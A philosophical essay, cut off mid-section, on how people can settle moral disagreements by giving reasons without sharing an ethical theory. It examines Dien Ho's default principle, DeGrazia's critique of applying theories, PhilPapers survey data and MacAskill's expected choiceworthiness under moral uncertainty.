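# Settling Moral Disagreements by Giving Reasons, Without Agreeing on an Ethical Theory

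## Moral theories, moral pluralism and reasons

People who have to make a decision together often disagree about what morality requires, sometimes because they hold different general accounts of what makes an action right. Philosophers have argued over those accounts for centuries without settling on one, but hospitals, courts and families have to decide in the meantime. In *Making Ethical Progress without Ethical Theories*, the philosopher Dien Ho (2015) argues that people can often resolve a moral disagreement by giving each other reasons, even while the theoretical argument stays open. He begins with the case of a young couple.

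A woman and her partner plan to have a child. A month into the pregnancy, she realises that she is not ready to combine work, education and a family. Her partner wants her to carry the child to term and reminds her that she committed herself to the pregnancy. Should she be allowed to end it against his wishes?

A utilitarian, who judges actions by the well-being they produce, might conclude that the woman ought to end the pregnancy because doing so would do the most good in the long term. A deontologist, who judges actions by duties, might reply that she made a promise and has a duty to keep it. Ho is right to write "might" in both places, because a utilitarian who expected the partner to grieve for years could reach the opposite verdict, and so could a deontologist who doubted that a plan to have a child amounts to a promise. This flexibility doesn't help the couple. If she reasons as a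 utilitarian and he as a deontologist, each can reason without error and reach a different answer, and neither has given the other a reason to change theories.

Ho took the conflict from the U.S. Supreme Court case *Planned Parenthood of Central Missouri v. Danforth* (1976). A 1974 Missouri law required a married woman to get her husband's written consent for an abortion in the first 12 weeks, unless a physician certified that the abortion was necessary to preserve her life. The state argued, much as the partner does, that because starting a family generally takes the consent of both spouses, a change begun "by mutual consent should be terminated only by mutual consent."

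Six of the nine justices voted to strike the rule down. Their main reason was that under *Roe v. Wade* (1973) the state could not forbid an abortion in the first trimester, and so could not give a husband the power to forbid one. The Court overruled *Roe* in 2022, so that reason no longer holds. Justice Blackmun, who wrote the majority opinion, granted that a devoted husband has a deep and proper concern in the matter and that the spouses would ideally decide together. But he wrote that when they disagree, only one view can prevail, and because the woman physically bears the child and the pregnancy affects her more directly, "the balance weighs in her favor."

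None of this answers Ho's question, which is moral and would remain whatever the law was. But a utilitarian and a deontologist could both take seriously Blackmun's comparison of how a pregnancy affects each spouse, and he made it without choosing between their theories. He did rely on a constitutional right whose existence was disputed.

### Ethical theories and metaethics

An ethical theory, or framework, is a general account of what makes actions right or wrong, meant to be used to judge particular cases. Philosophers traditionally sort these theories into three families, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) records some debate about how well the division holds up. Consequentialists judge an action by the good it brings about, such as friendship, knowledge or pleasure. Utilitarianism is the best-known version, and many utilitarians think only happiness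 ultimately matters. Deontologists think morality is fundamentally a matter of principles. LibreTexts' *Ethical Pluralism* contrasts followers of Immanuel Kant, for whom the basic value is the person, with utilitarians, for whom it is happiness. Virtue ethicists start from how a person should be, and would ask what an honest and considerate person would do in the couple's place.

Metaethicists ask what moral claims are, whether any of them are true and how anybody could know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* illustrates this with Plato's *Republic*, where Glaucon treats justice as a convention that people adopt for the sake of peace, and Socrates treats it as a standard for judging conventions. Either view is compatible with many opinions about what justice demands. Two utilitarians can differ over physician-assisted suicide, according to the Internet Encyclopedia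 of Philosophy's *Metaethics*, while two people with rival ethical theories can agree completely about the status of morality.

One metaethical question is what the couple's disagreement consists in. A moral realist, who believes that moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks, would say that the couple hold incompatible beliefs, at most one of which is true. A non-cognitivist, who takes moral convictions to be attitudes such as desires, would say that the couple have desires that cannot both be satisfied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* points out that the two philosophers can still agree on what a typical moral disagreement looks like and how people behave in one. Ho thinks that the couple can leave such questions alone, but *Is Moral Expertise Possible* (2016) rejects this position.

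### Pluralism and relativism

In bioethics, "moral pluralism" usually means that people hold different ethical theories and moral outlooks. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* observes that medical ethicists, too, disagree about particular cases, general principles and whole frameworks. MedEthEx, an early computer program for giving physicians ethical advice, learned from a professional medical ethicist. She went through cases such as a patient's refusal of treatment, rated each possible response on four duties (to respect autonomy, to avoid harm, to do good and to be just), and marked the response she judged right. Because the program needed one definite answer for every case, it could not learn from two trainers who disagreed.

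Value pluralism is the philosophical view that there are several basic values or duties and that no single value underlies them all. W. D. Ross, for instance, thought that we have a number of prima facie duties, each of which makes an action obligatory unless another duty conflicts with it, and that these duties share nothing from which they could be derived. Pluralism's opponents are monists, such as utilitarians who think friendship matters only so far as it adds to happiness. Confusingly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "moral pluralism" for this view as well.

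The fact that people hold different moral theories is independent of value pluralism, the view that there is more than one basic good. A committed utilitarian can admit that half her colleagues are Kantians and think them all mistaken. Two followers of Ross can agree that a promise and a woman's plans for her own life both matter, but weigh them differently. Value pluralists can also explain why someone who has chosen rightly can still reasonably regret what she gave up, which would be odd if the options had differed only in the amount of the same good. The woman in Ho's example might be right to end the pregnancy and still reasonably regret not keeping the commitment.

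The word "relativism" covers several positions. The Encyclopedia of Evolutionary Psychological Science's *Cultural and Moral Relativism* defines descriptive relativism as the view that moral disagreements between individuals or cultures are pervasive and irresolvable. This goes further than moral pluralism, since one can observe that people disagree without predicting that they always will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* applies the descriptive claim to disagreement between whole societies, whereas Ho's couple disagree within one household. Metaethical relativists hold that a moral judgment is true or false only relative to the standards of some person or culture. A value pluralist need not accept this, because she can hold that the several basic values bind everyone. If metaethical relativism were correct, the partner's "you ought to keep your promise" and the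 woman's "I need not" could both be true, each by its speaker's standards, but the couple would still have to decide what to do.

### Disagreements about facts, applications and values

People who disagree about a case may not disagree about moral theory. Many disputes about the death penalty are about its effects. One person believes that executions deter murderers, another does not, and better evidence could in principle bring them to agree. In other disputes, the parties share a principle but apply it under different conditions. People in one society may accept polygamy and people in another condemn it, although both would trace their judgments to the same basic principles if asked. Wong (1998), in *Descriptive relativism*, reports the relativist reply that such explanations have limits. On this view, two people can agree on every fact and circumstance and still differ over whether it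 is right to sacrifice one innocent person for the sake of a hundred others, because they disagree about basic values.

The couple could be in any of these positions. They may disagree about how much money and help they will have once the child arrives. They may both believe in keeping commitments but disagree about whether agreeing to try for a child commits a woman to continuing the pregnancy. Or he may believe that the foetus has a moral status that she thinks it lacks, in which case forecasting the household's finances won't help. A real argument is likely to mix these disagreements, so two people may need to talk for a while before either knows what they disagree about.

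It is hard to say how many moral disagreements come from differences in basic values, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats all confident estimates as premature. Philosophers call a moral disagreement radical if it would persist even in the most favourable conditions that human inquirers can hope for. A possible example comes from the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who asked why certain kinds of violence are more common among white Americans in the South than in the North. They attributed the difference to a Southern "culture of honor", which permits a man to respond harshly even to a minor insult. They traced this culture to settlers from herding economies, where a reputation for retaliation protected one's cattle. John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich argue that this moral difference would plausibly persist in ideal conditions, though they grant that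 their conclusion is tentative. A sceptic can answer that few people on either side have examined their views about honour systematically.

Even professional philosophers, who have examined their views, still divide into utilitarians and Kantians. Derek Parfit thought it too early to despair over this, because people have pursued secular moral reasoning for a relatively short time and may yet converge. He may be right, but the couple must decide within weeks. A disagreement that more evidence or longer reflection would eventually resolve is still a disagreement when they have to decide, so Ho can begin his argument without knowing how much moral disagreement is radical.

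### What a reason is

In Ho's argument, a reason is a consideration that counts for or against an action. Philosophers call this a normative reason and distinguish it from a motivating reason, the reason for which somebody acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor, the British finance minister, who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason to introduce it. If she introduces it because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company, that motive explains her action but does not justify it. Similarly, the partner may object to the abortion because his parents have been pressing him for a grandchild. That would explain his objection, but the reason he offers the woman is her commitment.

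Reasons can be outweighed. If a joke is funny, that is a reason to tell it, and if it will embarrass someone, that is a reason not to. If the embarrassment outweighs the fun, one ought not to tell the joke. If neither reason outweighs the other, one may tell it but does not have to. The woman can therefore admit that her commitment is a reason to continue the pregnancy without conceding that she must.

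Most philosophers also take normative reasons to be facts. On that view, the partner's reminder gives her no reason if she never made the commitment, however sincerely he remembers it. Philosophers agree much less about what makes a fact count in favour of an action. On a desire-based account, the fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for Ronnie to go because Ronnie wants to dance. On a value-based account, the action must serve an end that is actually good. Others hold that the idea of a reason is too basic to explain in simpler terms. The choice of account could matter to the couple. On a desire-based account, the partner's wish for a child gives him reasons to act, but it would give her none unless his happiness served some desire of her own.

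### The dispute over ethics experts

Ho's proposal grew out of a dispute over whether anyone can be an expert in clinical ethics consultation. Clinical ethics consultants help clinicians, patients and families who face a moral problem over treatment. In *Keeping it Ethically Real*, an article in the *Journal of Medicine and Philosophy*, Ho (2016) sets out the sceptics' usual argument. They hold that an ethics expert would have to know the correct moral conclusions, which can be reached only with the correct ethical theory. Because ethicists cannot agree on which theory is correct, the sceptics conclude that nobody can claim this expertise.

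Alongside the logical worry, *The Notion of Neutrality in Clinical Ethics Consultation* describes a moral one, that people can hold well-justified but conflicting opinions about right and wrong and nobody is in a privileged position to adjudicate. If so, a consultant who tells a family what to do looks authoritarian. Several writers therefore want consultants to facilitate and mediate, and to leave the verdict to others. The outcome of this debate affects careers because, as Iltis and Sheehan (2016) explain in *Expertise, Ethics Expertise, and Clinical Ethics Consultation*, the language of expertise has become part of the argument about who is qualified to do the job.

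Defenders of the profession dispute different parts of the sceptics' argument. Rasmussen (2016), in *Clinical Ethics Consultants are not "Ethics" Experts*, calls the attack a red herring because decisions in clinical cases almost never rest on moral judgments alone, and consultants need skill in balancing moral considerations against other values. In the same issue of the journal, Ho challenges the premise that correct conclusions require a correct theory. He had made this argument a year earlier in the *AMA Journal of Ethics* article that describes the couple, and had applied it there to consultation services that make clear recommendations. The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities was hesitant about such services. Ho considers this hesitation unwarranted if it comes from a fear that consultants will impose their own values on people who do not share them.

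Shea (2024), in *The Ethics of Clinical Ethics*, finds that clinical ethicists mostly work from norms on which their profession agrees, and argues that such a consensus cannot escape the challenge of moral pluralism either. That is a fair warning to anyone who hopes to replace ethical theory with agreement, including Ho, although he starts from a much thinner agreement than a professional consensus. He claims that people who agree to settle a dispute by giving reasons have thereby accepted some rules for settling it, whatever ethical theory they hold. The main rule is the default principle, that a person may do as she wishes unless someone gives a compelling reason why she may not. Anyone who accepts this principle must also judge two cases alike when there is no relevant difference between them.

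## Deriving an answer from an ethical theory

If an ethical theory could settle the couple's dispute, Ho would hardly need a default principle. Most courses and textbooks in health care ethics encourage the hope that a theory could. They introduce the theories before topics such as confidentiality, euthanasia and abortion, as though a student had to choose a theory and apply it to the details of a case to get an answer. Ho calls this the "trickle-down" view, and DeGrazia (2023), in *Leveraging a Sturdy Norm*, calls it the application model.

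Joseph Fletcher, a pioneer of bioethics, argued in this way for permitting euthanasia in medicine. He started from the utilitarian principle that we should maximise expected happiness, counting everyone's interests equally. He then argued that euthanasia would spare patients needless suffering, save scarce medical resources, and break no rational moral rule. A reader who accepts Fletcher's principle can dispute only the facts, while one who rejects it has, so far, no reason to change her mind about euthanasia.

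### The argument from rival theories

Ho objects that the application model has a consequence that is plainly false. His argument goes like this:

1. To settle a moral dispute is to derive the answer from the correct ethical theory.
2. The people in the dispute hold different theories.
3. To choose between those theories they would need a further justification, and they would disagree about that too.
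4. So they cannot settle their dispute.
5. But people often do settle moral disputes.

These claims cannot all be true. Ho accepts that people hold different theories and have no agreed way of choosing between them. He rejects the first claim, that settling a dispute means deriving the answer from the correct theory.

The argument depends largely on the step about further justification. Suppose a deontologist defends his theory by saying that it explains why promises bind us, and a utilitarian replies that it goes wrong whenever keeping a promise would make everybody miserable. To decide who is right, they need a standard for judging theories, and each will favour a standard that suits his own. The textbook that Ho uses in his courses, by Bonnie Steinbock, Alex London and John Arras, outlines fifteen ethical and metaethical theories in its introduction. It advises readers to decide when utilitarian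 considerations should prevail and when to stick to absolute principles, but a utilitarian and a Kantian would follow that advice differently.

Ho's conclusion that on the application model "no moral problem can be solved" is too strong, because some disputes arise between people who share a theory. DeGrazia gives the example of people in the Catholic natural law tradition who discuss whether a nation was right to enter a war. They can argue from the theory of just war that they all accept. The argument therefore applies only to people whose different theories lead them to conflicting verdicts, and it works only if those people in particular often settle their disputes.

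When three siblings agree on how to care for their dying father, nobody checks whether each of them had an ethical theory or whether their theories clashed, so it is hard to establish that they agreed without deriving the answer from a theory. Ho's best answer is that most people have no worked-out theory. He points out that most people would find it odd to decide whether to continue a pregnancy by asking if it maximises utility, and he thinks that those who do cite a theory often do so after they have made up their minds. One clear case in which people with no theory settled a disagreement by giving reasons would be enough to show that settling a disagreement does not consist in deriving an answer from a theory.

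A defender of the model can say that the siblings ended their disagreement without solving it. The youngest may have given in because she was tired, or they may all have agreed on something wrong. On this defense, the model concerns how people ought to justify their choices, not how they usually make them. Ho anticipates this objection. He writes that philosophers who concluded that we are all radically wrong in how we reason about morality would be like a linguist who studies a native speaker of French and decides that she doesn't speak French.

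The comparison with French is imperfect, however, because what French speakers say largely determines what counts as correct French, whereas people reasoned their way to accepting slavery for centuries and it was still wrong. So the fact that people reason without theories doesn't show that they reason well. But it does mean that anyone who thinks moral answers must be derived from a theory has to explain why nearly everyone who has ever tried to justify a moral choice to somebody else has failed.

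Ho also compares moral reasoning with research in genetics. A biologist who works with DNA relies on the rule that adenine pairs with thymine and cytosine with guanine. Hydrogen bonding explains this rule, but she rarely has to think about hydrogen bonds in her everyday work. Ho suggests that people similarly use moral rules of thumb to work out what to do, and can leave theorists to explain why the rules hold.

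This illustrates well how people can use a rule without knowing what explains it, but it is less helpful for understanding disputes. Biologists agree on their pairing rules, whereas the couple face a rule about keeping commitments and a rule about deciding for oneself that support opposite answers. Ho himself says that we readily abandon a moral rule of thumb when it seems wrong for the situation, which geneticists don't do with base pairing.

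### DeGrazia's three limits

DeGrazia makes a more cautious case against the application model. He grants that ethicists sometimes apply a theory and get a significant result, as Fletcher did. But he thinks the model has limited use because it is unclear which theory is best, a theory may give no definite verdict, and the people one has to persuade may not accept the theory.

The uncertainty about theories extends beyond the choice between utilitarianism and deontology. Many utilitarians would reject Fletcher's starting point, some because they deny that happiness is all that makes a life go well, and others because they think people should follow rules that generally do good instead of calculating the effects of each action. Differences between theories matter in practice whenever they lead to different policies. Classic libertarians, for instance, would favour permissive gun laws, while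 most consequentialists would favour much stricter ones.

Someone who accepts an ethical theory may still find that it doesn't answer her question. Kant held that we should treat human beings as ends in themselves, and never merely as means. DeGrazia asks what this principle implies for an emergency department that has to decide whom to treat first. A nurse could give priority to the patients who arrived earliest, to those in greatest need, or to those most likely to benefit, and in each case claim to be treating every patient as an end. A utilitarian nurse's principle does determine an order of treatment, the one that would produce the most well-being, but nobody in a crowded waiting room can work out what that order is.

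An ethicist may also have to convince colleagues on a ward round or readers of a journal, few of whom will share her confidence in her theory. She could try to prove the theory to them first, but that would take a long time and probably fail. DeGrazia compares simply announcing what follows from one's theory to arguing that hospitals should adopt a certain structure because Marxism recommends it. Most people are not Marxists, so this argument gives them no reason to favor that structure.

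DeGrazia allows that a person convinced of an ethical theory might still consult it when making private decisions, such as whether to eat meat or how much to give to charity, because in those decisions it doesn't matter whether anybody else agrees.

DeGrazia has a further objection that applies even there. Deriving a verdict from a theory makes sense only if we have better grounds for the theory than for the verdict, and often we don't. It is far more obvious that no legal system should permit slavery than that any particular ethical theory is correct. He finds the same pattern in perception. He is certain that there is a laptop on his lap, although he cannot decide whether he perceives it directly or only through something in his mind.

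That seems right about slavery, but in the cases people bring to ethics committees, neither side's verdict is beyond doubt. A defender of the model could say that a theory should help with these cases. We might test theories against the judgments we are sure of, then apply the one that passes to the cases we are unsure of. But several theories pass this test. Utilitarians, Kantians and virtue ethicists can all condemn slavery, and they still disagree about euthanasia.

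### How philosophers divide

Philosophers would presumably know if one ethical theory had clearly won, but none had majority support in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which 1,785 professional philosophers completed. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports that 37.0% accepted or leaned toward virtue ethics, 32.1% deontology, 30.6% consequentialism, and 18.2% another answer. The figures add up to more than 100% because respondents could choose more than one answer. If one counts only the respondents who chose a single theory, virtue ethics had 25.0%, consequentialism 21.4% and deontology 19.7%.

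So no theory comes near a majority, and each of the survey's families of theories is broad enough to include philosophers who disagree a good deal. Only 23% of the philosophers whom Bourget and Chalmers invited completed the survey, and more than half of the respondents worked in the United States. But the non-respondents would have to favor one theory very heavily to produce a consensus among everyone invited.

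Philosophers show little sign of moving toward a consensus, either. Bourget and Chalmers ran an earlier survey in 2009, and among the people who answered both, most positions gained or lost less than two percentage points in relative strength. They take this to support the common impression that philosophers rarely change their views. Individuals may change their views a little more often than the totals suggest, since switches in opposite directions cancel out.

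### Could one of the theories still be correct?

This much disagreement does not show that every ethical theory is false. If four friends add up a restaurant bill and get four different totals, the bill still has a correct total. Most philosophers seem to think of ethics this way, since 62.1% of the respondents accepted or leaned toward moral realism even though they divided so evenly over ethical theories.

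Ho's argument doesn't require all the theories to be false, though his wording can suggest that it does. "Solving" a moral problem can mean finding the right answer, or finding an answer that the people who disagreed can all accept. A woman who held the correct theory and applied it without mistakes would have solved her problem in the first sense, whatever her partner thought, but she would not have settled their dispute. The application model could therefore be a good account of what makes an answer right but a poor account of how people with different theories can decide something together, and only the second matters to Ho's project.

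She also has to ask how sure she can be that her theory is correct. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that we should lose some confidence in a moral view when equally intelligent, well-read and reflective people reject it. They may have had experiences or heard arguments that would change our minds, or one of us may be biased or have made a mistake. Derek Parfit, who hoped that secular moral reasoning would eventually converge, goes at least as far in a passage quoted in *Konvergenz und regulative Funktion* (2016). He writes that if we have no reason to think we are more likely to be right than those who disagree with us, this "should at least make us doubt our view".

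Some philosophers disagree, and think that a person who has in fact weighed the arguments correctly may remain confident, however many others have weighed them differently. Even if these philosophers are right, their view doesn't help two people who each believe that they are the one who weighed the arguments correctly.

### Might the theories converge?

One could also defend the application model by arguing that the theories agree more than they appear to. DeGrazia notes that if all respected theories had the same implications, we could apply any of them and trust the result, although we might then wonder why we needed them.

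Parfit tried to show something close to this in *On What Matters* (2011). He took what he considered the best versions of three theories. On his Kantian theory, we should follow the principles that everyone could rationally will to be universal laws; on rule consequentialism, those that would make things go best if they were universal laws; and on contractualism, those that nobody could reasonably reject. Parfit argued that everyone has strong impartial reasons to want things to go best, and that no one's personal reasons are strong enough to defeat them. If so, everyone could rationally will the principles that rule consequentialists recommend. He also thought it very likely that these are the only principles that nobody could reasonably reject. All three theories would then support the same principles.

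McNaughton and Rawling, in *Parfit’s ‘Triple Theory’ and its Troubles*, report that Parfit saw this convergence as evidence that he was on the right track. He compared it to climbers starting on different sides of a mountain and meeting at the top.

The argument depends on Parfit's claim about reasons, which several critics reject. A principle might make things go best overall but require a mother to let her own child die to save two strangers. Parfit has to say that she could rationally will this principle, but many people would say that her reasons to save her child are stronger than any impartial reason she has to accept it. A utilitarian and a Kantian are likely to disagree about this too, and if they do, the argument runs into the same dispute it was supposed to settle.

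Even if the argument works, it reconciles improved versions of these theories, which are not necessarily the versions that people hold. It leaves out utilitarians who judge each action separately by its effects, because they are not rule consequentialists. It also leaves out virtue ethicists, although more PhilPapers respondents favoured virtue ethics than any other theory. And people who agree on a principle may still not know what it implies. The emergency department staff could all accept the principle about treating patients as ends and still have to decide who goes first.

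Different theories might instead give the same answer in particular cases. Bourget and Chalmers's PhilPapers results offer some support for this. Of those who answered, 81.7% considered first-trimester abortion permissible when there are no special circumstances, and 75.1% considered capital punishment impermissible. No more than 37% of respondents favored any single theory, so these majorities almost certainly include people who hold different ones.

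Whether the theories produced the agreement is less certain. The respondents had similar educations and, to some extent, similar politics (53.0% favoured socialism and 29.5% capitalism), so they may have brought their views on abortion and executions to their theories instead of deriving them from the theories. They divided on other cases. When asked whether one ought to push a man off a footbridge to save five people on the track below, 56.0% said no and 22.0% said yes, and slightly under half thought eating meat was permissible.

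DeGrazia expects plausible theories to overlap a great deal, since any theory that permitted slavery or gratuitous cruelty would lose its supporters. He is also attracted to Parfit's view that the best theories are gradually converging. But when theories agree on a case, people can appeal to the shared verdict without invoking the theories, as Ho recommends. Agreement on those cases doesn't help people choose which theory to apply when theories disagree, as they do about the man on the footbridge.

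### Spreading confidence over several theories

If we cannot tell which theory is correct, perhaps we should not choose one. MacAskill and colleagues ask how a person should act when she is unsure which ethical theory is true. They represent her confidence in each theory as a number between 0 and 1, which they call her credence. They use "choiceworthiness" to mean how strong the reasons for an option are according to a given theory.

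Someone unsure which ethical theory is true could follow the one in which she has the highest credence. MacAskill and colleagues call this rule My Favorite Theory and show that its recommendations are erratic. Suppose Sophie has a credence of 0.4 in a non-consequentialist theory, on which it is wrong to kill one person to save ten, and 0.6 in hedonistic utilitarianism, on which it is wrong not to. Under the rule, she should kill the one. Then she learns that hedonistic utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions, and she divides her 0.6 equally between them. The non-consequentialist theory is now her favourite, so she must not kill, although she is no more confident than before that killing is wrong.

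She would avoid this by choosing the option that is most likely to be right, since killing has a 0.6 chance of being right however she divides up her theories. But then she would ignore how wrong each option might be. Suppose that someone is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters, and has three options. The first is permissible if it doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does. The reverse is true of the second. The third is slightly wrong either way, so someone who only cared about the chance of being right would never choose it. MacAskill and colleagues think that a person in this position should choose the third option, and most people would probably agree.

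For theories whose scores are comparable, they therefore recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness. One multiplies each option's score on each theory by one's credence in that theory, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. People commonly deal with uncertain facts in the same way, such as the chance that a drug will work.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that ethics can be treated in the same way, even though a basic moral theory is not true by chance. They compare it to mathematics. Chance doesn't determine whether the thousandth digit of π is a 7, but someone who hasn't worked it out should give that a probability of one in ten, and should pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the digit is a 7.

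Suppose, then, that a person has credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in three theories, which score two options as follows.

| Theory | Credence | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | −20 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 5 |

The expected choiceworthiness of each option is:

- Option 1: (0.5 × 10) + (0.3 × −20) + (0.2 × 0) = 5 − 6 + 0 = −1
- Option 2: (0.5 × 0) + (0.3 × 0) + (0.2 × 5) = 0 + 0 + 1 = 1

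Option 2 scores 1 and option 1 scores −1, even though the theory in which she has most confidence favours option 1. Option 2 scores higher because option 1 is so bad on theory B.

If we halve all of theory B's scores, its score for option 1 becomes −10. The total for option 1 is then 5 − 3 + 0 = 2, and the total for option 2 is still 1, so option 1 now ranks higher. The ranking reverses whenever theory B's scores are reduced to less than two-thirds of their original size.

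Halving theory B's scores doesn't change the theory. A theory of this kind ranks the options and fixes how large the gaps between them are relative to each other, and doubling every score, halving it or adding 7 to it changes neither. If the function *CW* represents the theory, then so does *k* × *CW* + *c*, for any positive number *k* and any number *c*. Switching between Celsius and Fahrenheit is a similar change of scale. We can work out how to convert between those scales because two thermometers can measure the same bath, but there is no obvious equivalent way to compare the scales of two ethical theories.

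MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with utilitarianism and prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Suppose that a drug would give Annie nine more years of life. A utilitarian counts this as nine units, whatever her age. A prioritarian might value a life at the square root of its length. The drug is then worth one unit if Annie is 16, because √25 − √16 = 1, but only about half a unit if she is 64, because √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54. If we assume that both theories attach the same importance to saving Annie, the rate for converting one scale into the other depends on her age. One prioritarian unit would equal nine utilitarian units if she is 16, and nearly twice as many if she is 64.

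One response is to rescale the theories' scores so that each theory has equal influence. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best available option as equally good on every theory, and the worst as equally bad. In the example above, the better option would then score 1 on each theory and the worse option 0. Option 1 would get 0.5 from theory A, and option 2 would get 0.3 from theory B and 0.2 from theory C, so they would tie. MacAskill and colleagues reject Lockhart's version and prefer to equalise the variance of each theory's scores (how widely they spread around their average). The two options tie again if we apply this method to them alone, but they may not if we rescale over all the options that anyone could ever face, which MacAskill and colleagues also consider.

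So the same credences and theories can favour option 1, favour option 2 or produce a tie, depending on the scale. This may be tolerable for a single person torn between theories. MacAskill and colleagues think that comparisons between theories are often meaningful, and some do seem natural. For example, if Peter Singer is right about our duties to the very poor, failing to give is gravely wrong, and if he is mistaken, giving is at worst a slight error. Some choices need no common scale. A diner who would enjoy the foie gras and the risotto equally, and suspects that animal welfare might matter, should order the risotto, since no theory she takes seriously counts against it.

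The problem is harder for two people who have to decide together. A believer in theory B thinks option 1 is a grave wrong, and will see the halved scores as a way of making his concern look small. A believer in theory A will say that the original scores let theory B dominate the others. Neither can settle this by consulting a theory, because each theory fixes only its own scale. They need a further reason to choose one scale over another, and they will probably disagree about it for much the same reasons they disagreed about the theories.

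They may also have different credences. Suppose they accept the original scores, but one of them has credences of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. For her, option 1 scores 6 − 4 + 0 = 2 and option 2 scores 1, so she favours option 1 while he favours option 2, even though they agree on every score and on the rule for combining them. They could agree to average their credences and give each theory equal weight, as two people might agree to toss a coin. But then they would be bound by their agreement about how to decide rather than by any of the theories.

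## The default principle and the burden of giving reasons

Ho thinks that people who argue about what is right have agreed, perhaps without noticing, to decide by reasons what each of them may do. They could instead have fought, drawn straws, offered bribes or shamed each other into giving way. He infers that none of them can impose on another without a reason. This leads him to the default principle that a person may do what she wishes unless there is a compelling reason why she may not.

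Ho does not define "compelling" at this stage. He compares the principle to the rule that the team with the higher score wins, which one can state before explaining how a team scores.

The principle applies to asymmetric disagreements, in which A wants to do something and B wants A not to do it. When two patients need the same liver, neither is trying to stop the other from living as she pleases, so Ho classes their disagreement as symmetric. The default principle does not resolve it.

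### Ho's derivation

Ho sets out the argument in nine steps. Slightly reworded, with X standing for whatever A wants to do, they are:

1. In an asymmetric disagreement, either A has to justify doing X or B has to justify stopping her.
2. If A has to justify doing X, then she may not do X without a justifying reason.
3. If B has to justify stopping A, then he may not stop her without a justifying reason.
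4. If B may not stop A, then A may do X.
5. If A may not do X without a justifying reason, then she may not do X without one even when she is all by herself.
6. But when A is all by herself, she may do X without a justifying reason.
7. So it is false that A may not do X without a justifying reason (from 5 and 6).
8. So in an asymmetric disagreement, B may not stop A without a justifying reason (from 1 and 7, with the help of 2 and 3).
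9. So in an asymmetric disagreement, A may do X unless B justifies stopping her (from 8 and 4).

Ho argues by elimination that either A or B must carry the burden of giving reasons, and that it can't be A. He imagines her alone on a desert island and thinks it would be absurd to say that she needs a moral justification to swim before breakfast or sing all afternoon, so the burden falls on B. Ho connects the island with the state of nature, the condition without government that Enlightenment philosophers imagined. He thinks much of the idea's appeal came from the insight that ethical questions arise only when people's interests conflict.

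The conclusion follows from the steps, provided that "she may not do X without a justifying reason" means the same in step 2 as in step 5.

### The verdict on the couple

The woman wants to end the pregnancy and her partner wants her not to, so she is A and he is B, and he has to give the reasons. If his reasons remain inconclusive after everyone has examined them, Ho concludes that she may end the pregnancy, even if she offers nothing in defence of her own preference. This favours the person who wants to act, which Ho calls a permissive bias.

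The partner, however, has offered the woman's commitment as a reason. The default principle determines what follows if that reason isn't good enough, or if nobody can tell, but it doesn't determine whether the reason is good enough. Two people hardly need the principle if they already agree that a plan to have a child doesn't bind the woman, and if they disagree about that, they will also disagree about whether the partner has met his burden. The principle therefore matters most when the reasons on both sides have been heard and the case is still in doubt.

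Ho extends the permissive bias to disagreements that rest on a difference in values. He thinks that values typically come from subjective preferences, so there is, by definition, no reason to limit A's freedom when a dispute comes down to them. But a man who believes that a foetus has a right to life thinks this is a truth about the foetus, not a preference of his, and that it gives the woman a reason whether or not either of them likes it. Ho needs a claim about what moral values are to tell him that his conviction supplies no reason, though he had hoped that the couple could avoid metaethics.

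Conservative ethicists have complained that their field has a liberal slant, and Ho accepts that the permissive bias resembles what they complain about. But he thinks the bias comes from the ground rules of settling conflicts by reasons, which conservatives also accept whenever they argue, rather than from liberal values. He adds that anyone who attributes the bias to liberal values must argue for that claim, and that proving it seems impossible because the proposed source is a set of values.

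That last reply puts the burden of proof on the critic in a dispute about who should bear it. It also requires too much of her by making her trace the history of the bias. Ho's derivation is supposed to show that no one can sincerely agree to settle disputes by reasons and reject the permissive bias without contradicting himself, so she only has to describe someone who could.

### Must exactly one side carry the burden?

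The first step offers only two options. Suppose a woman wants to sell the piano she and her brother learned to play on, and he wants her to keep it. They would probably each explain why and then try to judge whose reasons were better. Neither would expect to win by staying silent. If people can weigh the reasons on both sides, it isn't obvious that either side has a special burden.

Ho could answer that weighing reasons sometimes ends in a draw, and someone must still act. The couple does face this difficulty. The pregnancy will continue unless the woman ends it, so postponing the decision gives the partner what he wants, and they need a rule for cases of doubt.

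They could choose from several default rules, though. Edna Ullmann-Margalit's "On Presumption" (1983), a standard work on the subject, separates why we need a presumption from which side it should favor. A criminal court needs some rule for doubtful cases, but a presumption of guilt would end trials as effectively as a presumption of innocence. We prefer the presumption of innocence largely because we think it is worse to punish an innocent person than to release a guilty one. Similarly, Ho needs the premise that it is worse to stop someone without good reason than to let her act without good reason. A liberal will accept this. A traditionalist might prefer to leave things as they are when in doubt, and a cautious person might side with whoever would suffer more from a mistake. Both can listen to every argument first and use their rule only when the arguments don't settle the matter.

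Step 4 also needs care. If a man has promised to come to his sister's wedding but decides to stay at home out of laziness, his neighbour has no business dragging him to the church. It doesn't follow that the man may stay at home. Following the jurist Wesley Hohfeld, lawyers and philosophers distinguish a liberty to do something, which is the absence of a duty not to do it, from a claim that others not interfere. The man has a claim against his neighbour's interference, but because of his promise he has no liberty to miss the wedding.

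Ho asked whether the woman should be allowed to end the pregnancy against her partner's wishes, and a claim against interference may be enough to answer that question. But the partner may already accept that he cannot force her, and be arguing that she would wrong him by ending the pregnancy. If so, showing that he may not stop her does not help settle their disagreement.

### What the island shows

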